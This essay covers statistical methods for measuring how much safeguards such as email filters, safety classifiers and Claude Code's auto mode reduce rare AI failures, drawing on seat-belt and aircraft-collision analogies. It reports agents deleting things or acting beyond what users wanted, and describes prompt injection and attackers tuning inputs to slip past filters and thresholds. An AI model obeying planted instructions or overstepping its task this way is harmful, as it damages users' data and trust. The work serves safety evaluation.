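Suppose 1 task in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and the email filter cuts the agent's failure rate on those tasks from 8% to 2%. Over all tasks, the risk falls from 8 per million to 2 per million. An evaluator sampling ordinary tasks would need about three million in each condition to find 300 with planted instructions. If the evaluator instead built 300 such tasks and ran them in both conditions, the agent would fail about 24 without the filter and 6 with it. The 95% interval for the reduction would be roughly 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points, which is enough to show that the filter works.

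To convert a risk reduction measured on hazardous tasks into a reduction over all tasks, the evaluator has to know what share of tasks are hazardous. The risk ratio doesn't depend on that share, because it cancels.

| Tasks with the hazard | Failures per million, off → on | Absolute reduction per million | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 1.6 → 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 → 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
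| 1 in 2,000 | 40 → 10 | 30 | 0.25 |

*SCARCE* (2026) treats a chatbot's users similarly. Most are harmless, and the evaluator can vary the fraction who are attackers.

The share cancels only if the hazard is equally common in both conditions and the agent never fails when the hazard is absent. If the agent also fails six times per million tasks for reasons nobody thought to test, the true rates are 14 and 8 per million. The filter still prevents six failures per million tasks, but the ratio is 0.57 instead of 0.25.

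The test tasks also have to closely resemble the hazards that the agent will meet. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safety training of the models they tested. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording. Testing a control on three hundred copies of a single wording could therefore give a very misleading estimate of its effect on that hazard.

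### Importance sampling

A model may fail very rarely even when the hazard is present. In importance sampling, the evaluator runs a modified version of the system that fails often, then gives each run a weight to correct for the change:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

Here n is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability that the real system would produce run x, q(x) is the probability that the modified system would, and f(x) is 1 if run x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the modified system can produce every failure that the real one can.

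Suppose the real agent forwards a private message in 10 of every 100,000 hazardous tasks. In 2 of these it obeys a planted instruction, and in the other 8 it mistakes the attacker for a colleague. A good modified version might obey in 10% of runs and make the mistake in 40%. Every failure then has the same weight, 0.0002 (0.00002 / 0.1 or 0.00008 / 0.4). A test of 100 runs would produce about 50 failures and an estimate of 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which matches the real agent's failure rate.

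A bad modified version might obey in 49.9% of runs but make the mistake in only 0.1%. It fails just as often, but the weights are 0.00004 for obeying and 0.08 for the mistake. About 90% of 100-run tests wouldn't include the mistake and would give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000, five times too low. A test that included it once would give about 82 in 100,000, eight times too high, and that single run would account for 98% of the estimate.

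A test that never produces one type of failure can ruin a comparison between an agent with a control and the same agent without it. Suppose the agent's risk of failure is 10 in 100,000, of which 2 come from obeying planted instructions and 8 from a mistake that never occurs in the test. A control that stops the agent from obeying planted instructions, but not from making the mistake, lowers the risk from 10 to 8 in 100,000. The test's estimate falls from 2 to 0, so the control looks perfect. A control that stops only the mistake removes 80% of the risk, but the same test would show no effect.

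The usual check for this problem is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each failing run. It is about 1 in the test with one heavy run, which is a clear warning. But when a test misses the mistake entirely, all the observed weights are equal and the effective sample size is about 50, so the check can't reveal a type of failure that never appeared.

In early work on this problem, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text would make a model predict a particular token (a word or part of a word). They used small models with one, two or four layers. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight kinds of random text, then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method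 could run the model only about 65,000 times.

The importance sampling methods were the most accurate. On the four-layer model, the better of them had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.62 for guessing the same probability for every token. A method whose estimates were always 3.8 times too low would also have a loss of 1.48, so even the best method was too inaccurate to detect a control that halves the risk. The reported losses also understate the error in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have.

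More recent methods work on whole answers. Angell and colleagues made open chat models less safe by shifting their internal activity while they wrote. A larger shift produces more harmful answers but makes the modified model less like the real one. With a well-chosen shift, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per question and left out questions where none of those samples was harmful. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates for much rarer failures, including the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4.

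In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated much rarer failures by training a copy of the model to fail more often while keeping the weights stable. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on the small model GPT-2, 128 samples from the trained copy put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. This is a large improvement over ordinary sampling, which would need tens of millions of runs to produce one such event, but an error of that size still hides most differences between controls.

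The comparison is much easier if the control only blocks finished answers. The evaluator can then use the same runs for both conditions, counting every failure with the control off and only those that get past the filter with it on. Each run has the same weight in both conditions, so much of the error cancels. Refusal training changes what the model writes, so p(x) and each run's weight differ between conditions. A modified system that produces all the important failures of one model may also miss those of the other. The methods of Angell and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also require access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have.

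### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting turns one very rare event into a series of likelier ones. The evaluator needs a score s for how close a run is to failing, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, the last of which is failure itself. Then:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

Six steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million. The usual procedure is:

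1. Start with a group of runs, such as 2,000, and score them.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the runs reach it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and vary the copies at random without letting any fall below the level.
4. Repeat until the level is failure, then multiply the shares.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to Wu and Hilton's models and kinds of text. Text is hard to vary gradually, so they varied the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token. Their score was the target token's lead over the strongest alternative. This lead is negative until the model predicts the target. They kept 40% of the group at each level, so estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 levels.

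They also introduced a new scoring rule. Under Wu and Hilton's rule, an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, which is why those estimates needed adjusting. The new rule keeps the loss finite:

loss = q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to p

Here q is the true probability, p is the estimate and ε is a very small number that prevents an infinite loss at zero. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low produces about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the low estimate produces nearly five times the loss of the high one.

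The table compares splitting with the better of two importance sampling methods and with QLD, an older method that recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent. Lower losses are better, but losses can be compared only at the same α.

| α | Layers | Importance sampling | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
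| 1.5 | 4 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 2 | 1 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, so it does best when underestimates are penalized more heavily. Importance sampling, which did best in Wu and Hilton's study, came last because it often returned zero and its estimates were not adjusted this time. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the QLD code, which improved QLD's results. Splitting's advantage at α = 1.5 is less certain than it looks in the table. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" probabilities of the rarest tokens are also rough estimates. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable of these probabilities, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at that setting.

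These errors would be a serious problem when comparing risk with a control on and off. Parulekar and Liu got nearly the same answer each time they repeated the splitting estimate for a token, so more runs wouldn't remove the error. Across tokens, the error had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the kind of text. If the on and off estimates had unrelated errors of 0.7 orders of magnitude each, their ratio would typically be wrong by a factor of about ten. Similar errors in both conditions would partly cancel, but the study doesn't show how much because it compared estimation methods, not controls.

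Some of the error comes from the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rarer. To vary the copies, the method has to assume a distribution for the model's internal activity. Parulekar and Liu tested several assumptions on 12 tokens, with random hexadecimal strings as input. Under a normal distribution, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one under the heavier-tailed distribution from their main experiments. A control that changes the model's internal activity, as extra safety training would, could therefore change the size of the error as well as the risk.

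A control can also block failure at the last step. Suppose an agent must complete six steps to fail, each with a 10% chance, and a permission check stops 99% of the harmful actions at the last one. The check lowers the chance of completing that step from 10% to 0.1%. Of 2,000 runs that reach it, about 200 fail without the check. With the check, about two fail, and the evaluator has a 14% chance of seeing none. But if the check affects nothing before the last step, the evaluator can start both conditions from the same runs that completed the fifth step. The first five probabilities then cancel in the ratio of failure rates, just as the share of hazardous tasks did, and the evaluator can devote the whole budget to the last step.

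Liu and colleagues use a related method that splits partly written answers and needs no assumption about the tail. Suppose a model has started 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The evaluator replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. The evaluator also keeps a random 50 of the other answers, which share the remaining 0.98. The model then continues all 100 answers. If only five answers turn out harmful and all five are copies, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

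Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the evaluator groups the answers, although poor grouping makes it noisier. The same weighted answers also remain valid if the definition of failure changes, so an evaluator testing an output filter can use one set to estimate both how often answers are harmful and how often they are harmful and not blocked. A control that changes what the model writes still needs a separate set of answers.

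### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict the worst inputs in a much larger deployment. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it will show the harmful behavior. This can be above zero even for a query that the model refused in the test. The method has four steps:

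1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as 1 in 90,000 for a deployment of 90,000 queries, and convert the score back into a probability.

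The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The largest values from many distributions follow one of a few patterns. When that pattern is the Gumbel distribution, the relationship in step 3 is approximately straight far enough into the tail.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. They mostly measured the probability that a query would elicit one specific harmful sentence about the substance, because this takes much less computation than sampling and grading many answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% of the forecasts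 were too low.

This accuracy is useful for deciding whether a failure is likely to appear at all, but a tenfold error can be much larger than the effect of a control. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000 with a control off and 1 in 2,000 with it on, a risk ratio of 0.5. If each forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimated ratio could be anywhere from 0.005 to 50, so the control could seem to remove 99.5% of the risk or to multiply it by 50.

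If 86% of forecasts fall within one order of magnitude of the true value, and their errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and independent with and without the control, a control that halves the risk would appear to increase it 38% of the time. One that removes 99% of the risk would appear to increase it only about 2% of the time. Using the same queries both times might make the errors more alike and improve the comparison, but Jones and colleagues didn't test this.

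The larger danger is that a control changes the shape of the tail beyond the range tested. Suppose a filter blocks most ordinary harmful answers but misses an unusual kind that only 1 query in 100,000 produces. The evaluator tests 1,000 queries with and without the filter, then extends the fitted line for each condition to rarer failures.

| Most dangerous query in every | Filter off | Filter on, from the test | Filter on, true |
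|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 60 |

According to the forecast, the filter cuts the risk from the worst query by a factor of 40, but it actually does nothing about that query. Both lines fit the tested queries perfectly, so the evaluator would have no warning. The forecast can also understate a filter's benefit if the filter does little against ordinary queries but reliably stops the worst ones. If a filter blocks a query every time, that query's elicitation probability is zero, which has no usable score. The evaluator can't fit the line as described if fewer than ten queries are left with a measurable probability.

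### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All four methods estimate a failure rate for a particular distribution of inputs, or for one fixed input. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but note that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model. An attacker who adapts to the control looks for inputs on which it fails and sends those, however rare they were before.

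Wu and Hilton suggest using a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything the system might receive. If the inputs then change, but none becomes more than K times as common as in the test distribution, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of K. With K = 1,000, a rate of one in a million would rise to at most 1 in 1,000. But this limit is useless if an attacker resends one successful email until it is billions of times more common than in the test distribution.

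In the email example, the filter cut the risk from 8 to 2 failures per million tasks because it worked on the emails in the test. The published email from the earlier example succeeds 60% of the time without the filter and 58% with it. If every attacker copies that email and attacks remain as rare as before, the filter prevents two failures per million tasks instead of six, a drop that no estimate based on the old emails could have predicted.

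## Evidence from deployed systems

Real traffic contains the attacks people actually send, so evaluators don't have to guess what attackers will do. But it only shows what happens with the control in place. Nobody sees what a blocked request would have led to, and the harm from an attack the control misses may go unnoticed.

In the earlier example, the email agent handled a million tasks, 1,000 of which contained an attack. Its filter prevented 60 harmful actions and stopped 9,990 harmless tasks. Suppose the filter blocked 750 of the attacks, 690 of which the model would have ignored anyway. The company's log contains 10,740 blocks. If users notice and report a quarter of the 20 harmful actions that still occur, the company knows of only 5 failures. It can't work out from either number that the filter prevented 60 harmful actions.

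Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

In shadow mode, a control records what it would have blocked but lets everything through, so the company can see how each case ends. If an agent takes 80 harmful actions and a shadow filter flagged 60 of them in advance, the filter could have prevented up to 60. This is usually an overestimate, because real blocks can prompt agents to look for another route and attackers to rephrase their requests.

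Shadow mode works well for a new control when the existing ones stay in force. It then estimates how much risk the new control would remove on top of them, which is its last-in contribution. It can't show whether the new control could replace an old one, because we still don't see what would have happened in the cases the old one blocks. Switching an active control to shadow mode removes its protection from everyone at once, which is unacceptable if a single failure could help someone build a weapon or destroy records that have no backup.

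A random holdout switches the control off for a small random share of traffic, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Suppose a confirmation step reduces how often the agent emails the wrong colleague from 0.5% of tasks to 0.1%. A 1% holdout from a million tasks would contain about 50 of these mistakes, compared with about 10 in 10,000 protected tasks. The same holdout would contain only about ten prompt injections and, on average, 0.8 harmful actions, so holdouts are most useful for frequent, low-stakes failures.

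Holdouts can greatly exaggerate a control's benefit when attackers retry. Suppose an attacker's email always works on an unfiltered agent and never on a filtered one. With a 1% holdout, the attacker needs 100 emails on average to reach an unfiltered task. Scaling that one success up to all traffic gives an estimate of 100 harmful actions prevented, but without the filter the attacker would have succeeded once and stopped. Assigning whole accounts to the holdout, rather than single tasks, reduces the problem. No holdout is acceptable for severe or irreversible harms. In those cases, the company should rerun blocked requests in an isolated copy of the system, as in the laboratory replays described earlier.

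A company can also release a random share of the tasks its control blocks, and release fewer of the riskier ones. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for the unequal chances of release:

harmful actions prevented ≈ Σ yᵢ / eᵢ

The sum runs over the released tasks, yᵢ is 1 if task i ended in harm and 0 otherwise, and eᵢ is the chance that the company would release it. Suppose another filter blocks 10,500 tasks:

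| Risk score | Blocked | Chance of release | Released | Ended in harm | Weight | Estimated harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| High | 500 | 0% | 0 | – | – | Unknown |

The estimate for the first two groups is 140. Without the weights, the evaluator would apply the overall rate of 5 in 820 to all 10,000 tasks and get only 61, because most of the released tasks were low-risk. But if the one harmful medium-score task had turned out safe, the estimate would have been 40. The estimate of 140 also leaves out the high-score tasks, which are too dangerous to release and may be where the filter prevents the most harm.

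The weights are correct only if the release probabilities are correct. If employees choose which tasks to release, the evaluator has to estimate those probabilities from past decisions. Employees may know things that the records don't include, such as who the sender is, and use them to release the safer tasks within each group, in which case the risk estimate will be too low.

A company can estimate a filter's effect without releasing any blocked tasks by comparing cases just above and just below the blocking threshold. If the filter blocks tasks that score 0.80 or more, tasks that score 0.79 and 0.80 are nearly alike except for the block. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 tasks just below the threshold end in harm, and 2 of every 1,000 just above it. Blocking then prevents about 28 harmful actions per 1,000 tasks at that score. This result helps the company decide whether to move the threshold,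 but it is weak evidence about tasks that score 0.99, which may be crude attacks that the model would ignore. The main bias comes from attackers who discover the threshold and adjust their emails to score just under it, which makes blocking look more effective than it is. An unusual cluster of cases just below the threshold is a warning sign of this.

In a staggered rollout, groups of users get the control at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Random order is best because users who volunteer to go first may be more careful than the rest. Attackers can distort the result by moving to the unprotected group. Suppose each half of the users suffers 40 harmful actions a month. After the first half gets a filter, its number falls to 10, but attackers move to the second half, where the number rises to 60. Comparing the two halves suggests that the filter prevents 50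 harmful actions a month, but the total has fallen only from 80 to 70. A staggered rollout is reasonable when the company needs the time anyway, but it isn't reasonable to delay a control already known to prevent severe harm just to get a comparison group.

A before-and-after comparison doesn't require withholding the control from anyone, but it is the weakest of these designs because anything else that changed could explain the result. Companies often add a control right after a wave of attacks, when failures would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing the results with those of a similar group that didn't get the control can help. If failures fall from 80 to 20 with the control and from 80 to 50 in the other group over the same weeks, the control probably accounts for only 30 of the 60 fewer failures.

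### Seat belts

Seat belt researchers have a similar gap in their data. The main US database of fatal crashes includes only crashes in which somebody died, so it leaves out those that everyone survived because of belts. Belted drivers may also have milder crashes because they drive more carefully. Evans (1986), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Belts in Preventing Fatalities*, dealt with both problems through double-pair comparison, which uses another person in the same car to account for the crash's severity.

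Kahane (2018) works through the method for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, in *A Preliminary Comparison of Seat Belt Use Coded in Crash Databases*. The data cover 30,665 cars that crashed between 1977 and 1985, each carrying a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died.

| Driver | Front passenger | Driver deaths | Passenger deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelted | Unbelted | 16,503 | 16,786 | 0.983 |
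| Belted | Unbelted | 288 | 589 | 0.489 |
| Unbelted | Belted | 374 | 226 | 1.655 |
| Belted | Belted | 739 | 895 | 0.826 |

In the first two rows, the passenger is always unbelted. Unbelted drivers died about as often as these passengers, and belted drivers about half as often, so belts reduced drivers' risk of death by 1 − 0.489/0.983 = 50.3%. The last two rows use belted passengers and give 50.1%, which suggests that the choice of passenger doesn't matter much. Evans made 46 such estimates, using passengers of different ages, in different seats, with and without belts. Their average was 41%, with a standard error of 4 points. The method gives only a relative reduction, because the number of crashes in which nobody died is unknown.

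Estimates of how much seat belts reduce the risk of death became less accurate when belt laws gave survivors a reason to lie. Many people with minor injuries leave their seats before the police arrive, so the police have to rely on what they say. When unbelted survivors claim they wore a belt, the death rate looks lower with belts and higher without them. The estimated reduction for front-seat occupants jumped from 48% in 1977–85 to 62% in 1986–99. It also rose for cars built in 1975–79, so better belts in newer cars can't explain the change. Electronic recorders in some cars later confirmed that belt use was overreported. In 2002, police reports put drivers' belt use in those cars at 94%, while the recorders put it at 60%. NHTSA has kept its older estimate of 45% for drivers of passenger cars.

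An evaluator could adapt this method to malicious emails that reach several agents at once. The evaluator would use one unfiltered agent as the companion and compare how often other agents, with and without the filter, fail relative to it. This adjusts for how dangerous each email is. The same reporting error could occur. If a company assumes its filter was running unless an incident prompts a check, it will count some safe runs without the filter as successes for the filter.

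### Aircraft collision avoidance

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, 15 to 35 seconds before a predicted collision, tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, describe it as a last layer of protection, after airspace structure and air traffic control. By 2007, jets had about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, far too few to compare collision rates with and without the system.

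Safety analysts instead simulate encounters between aircraft. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used a statistical model built from 393,077 encounters that radar had recorded over US airspace. They generated 500,000 encounters from it and simulated them with different equipment and pilot responses. Without TCAS, 0.30% of encounters led to a near mid-air collision. With it, the results were:

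| Situation | Risk ratio | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, at that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.59% | 5 |
| Both have TCAS but one pilot doesn't respond | 9.61% | 29 |
| The other aircraft doesn't have TCAS | 12.29% | 37 |

Simulating the same encounter both ways also separates two kinds of failure. An unresolved near collision happens with or without TCAS. An induced one happens only with TCAS, for example because its advice sends a pilot into the other aircraft's path. The risk ratio combines them:

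risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / near collisions without TCAS

In the last row of the table, TCAS reduces 300 near collisions to 37. If 30 of those were unresolved and 7 induced, the system would have prevented 270 and caused 7. If all 37 were unresolved, it would have prevented 263 and caused none. The ratio is the same in both cases, but only the first system has advice that needs fixing. Espindle and colleagues also found changes in both directions when they compared versions 7.0 and 7.1. Where version 7.1 changed the vertical distance between the aircraft, it increased it 91% of the time.

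These results depend on the modeled encounters and on how pilots respond. Assuming that both pilots always follow the advice would understate the remaining risk by a factor of six if one of them doesn't. Risk ratios are also lower in the US model than in a European one. Espindle and colleagues attribute this partly to more aircraft flying level in the US model, which makes their paths easier to predict. AI developers could similarly use recorded traffic to model the situations their agents meet, then simulate each one with and without a control. But unlike pilots, who aren't trying to collide, attackers would adapt to the control.

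### What AI developers have published

Most published figures from real traffic measure how often a control is triggered. In their paper on Constitutional Classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second for a closer check, and the system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused in normal use. These figures help Anthropic estimate computing costs and inconvenience to users. To measure risk reduction, the researchers would also have needed to count how many flagged exchanges produced harmful answers. The evidence that the classifiers resist attack comes from separate red-teaming.

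Claude Fable 5's fallback rates, which show how often its safeguards pass a request to another model, are also activity measures. At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. Two months later, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier to let more harmless ones through. It reports that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research requests. If so, protection changed little, and anyone who used fallbacks to measure harm prevented would wrongly conclude that most of the protection had gone.

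Sending a blocked request to a fallback model may also prevent less harm than refusing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found in the jailbreak behind the export controls. The classifier that Anthropic added to stop that jailbreak sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which might provide the same information. The consequences also depend on the product, since the fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but according to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, developers who use the Messages API don't get one by default.

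The performance lost to fallbacks is just as hard to measure from observed results. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards diverted. The two groups contain different tasks, and nobody saw how Fable 5 would have done on the diverted ones, so the 5.2-point gap doesn't measure that loss. Anthropic runs its classifiers on every user request to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so Fable's own traffic has no unprotected group for comparison. That is the right choice for biological weapons, but evidence on risk reduction therefore has to come from elsewhere.

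Anthropic has published more informative data about auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve commands. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the classifier on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, such as by deleting something it thought was in the way. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine (Wilson interval roughly 9% to 30%). It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees' agents.

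The 17% miss rate on known dangerous actions is more informative than an activity count, but it doesn't measure marginal risk reduction. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may miss more often. Anthropic also tuned the classifier's first stage on this test set, which could make the results look better than they would on new cases. The benefit also depends on what the classifier replaces. It would have stopped about 43 of the 52 actions if the agent had otherwise run without any checks, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may be less safe than an employee who carefully reviews every command.

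The number of sessions with a block doesn't show how much risk a classifier removes, because the blocks may be mistakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer's sessions included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing "real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4% per tool call, a session with 25 calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could explain the 10%.

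Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment that measures a marginal reduction in risk, though not in real use. During a coding task, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval prompt that displayed a dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, and auto mode stopped 937 of the same ones. Replacing the testers' approval with auto mode would cut the share of dangerous commands that get through from 86% to 11%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers stopped 6 that auto mode let through. The difference may be smaller for developers working on their own projects, because the testers had less to lose.

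The same announcement compares real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Of these figures, this comparison comes closest to measuring marginal risk reduction in real use, with manual approval as the condition where the control is off. If the two groups were otherwise alike, auto mode would remove 3.9 percentage points, or 62% of the risk.

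The manual and auto-mode sessions probably weren't alike. Before auto mode became the default in August, people used it only if they or their employers had chosen it, perhaps for different kinds of work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each involved serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Anthropic could get a much better estimate by assigning new users' default mode at random and counting serious harm across all their sessions. Both groups would still have protection, because manual approval is also a control.

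## From fewer failures to less harm

To convert a lower attack success rate into an amount of harm avoided, an evaluator has to estimate how many attacks there will be, how much damage each success does, how long attackers keep trying, and what they could achieve without the system. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes deployed risk as a function of exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, defense maturity and observability. A test with a fixed number of attacks doesn't measure exposure or impact.

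Some benchmarks call a failure rate "risk." *LatentRiskBench* (2026), which tests guardrails for workplace agents, defines a guardrail's residual risk as the share of risky test cases in which a forbidden final action still goes through. This is a fair way to compare guardrails on the same cases, but a company can't use it to estimate how many forbidden actions to expect in a year or how much harm each would cause.

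### What a successful attack is worth

An attack can get past a control without doing harm. Wang and colleagues tested guardrails for a household robot and measured separately how often the guardrail never intervened and how often the physical harm happened. Harm is usually rarer, because the robot may fail to carry out an instruction that it accepts. Alotaibi and Ahmed make the same point about text, where a prompt that passes a filter may still fail to get a harmful response from the model.

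An evaluation can also miss harm because of how it defines success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares ways of grading jailbreaks. In one set of 1,040 responses, 48 were labeled successful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only three of the 1,040 and none of the 48, because it looks for toxic language and most of the successful responses gave harmful instructions in neutral words. An evaluator who relied on this tool would have reported a success rate of 0.3% instead of 4.6%.

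Even a detailed harmful answer may be useless to the attacker. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) planted realistic mistakes in answers to dangerous questions, then checked whether graders lowered their scores. The keyword-based method that Sharma and colleagues had used for Constitutional Classifiers lowered the score for only 10.5% of the mistakes, while a method that compares each answer with reference answers did so for 50.9%. A keyword grader will therefore understate the benefit of a control that lets through only answers with serious errors.

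Successful attacks also differ in severity. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tested a defense for AI agents on 53 types of risk, and 105 attacks still succeeded. Five types accounted for 54 of them, including 16 cases of unauthorized access to an operating system and 9 scams aimed at financial clients. An overall success rate gives each of these the same weight as a minor breach of consent. The counts depend on how many test cases each type had, from five to ninety, so they don't show which failures would be most common in use.

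Suppose that 70 of the email agent's 80 harmful actions forward a trivial message, at a cost of $10 each, and the other 10 leak a client file, at a cost of $10,000 each. The total damage without the filter is $100,700. If the filter cuts the number of harmful actions from 80 to 20, the damage falls by 0.6% when all 60 blocked actions are trivial, and by 99.8% when they include all 10 leaks.

### The five steps and an example safety case

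The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats the problem as one of choosing a measure and a threshold. A developer has to know how to measure its safeguards, and what result would keep the risk acceptably low. The institute had earlier proposed five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
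2. List the safeguards that the deployed system will have.
3. Collect evidence of how well they work, together or individually.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

The AI Security Institute also recommends that third parties gather or review the evidence. But a developer could follow all five steps and still not know how to work out the level of risk in the fifth step from a red-teaming result in the third.

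Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe one way to do it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer argues that:

- the assistant can add significantly to this risk only by helping novices along one particular route;
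- the risk from that route stays below a set threshold as long as the safeguards work and the developer follows certain policies;
- the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment.

A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

Most of the evidence concerns the threshold. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfill them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). Each red-teamer's results form a curve that relates the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The curve measures a form of evasion effort in enough detail to use in a risk calculation.

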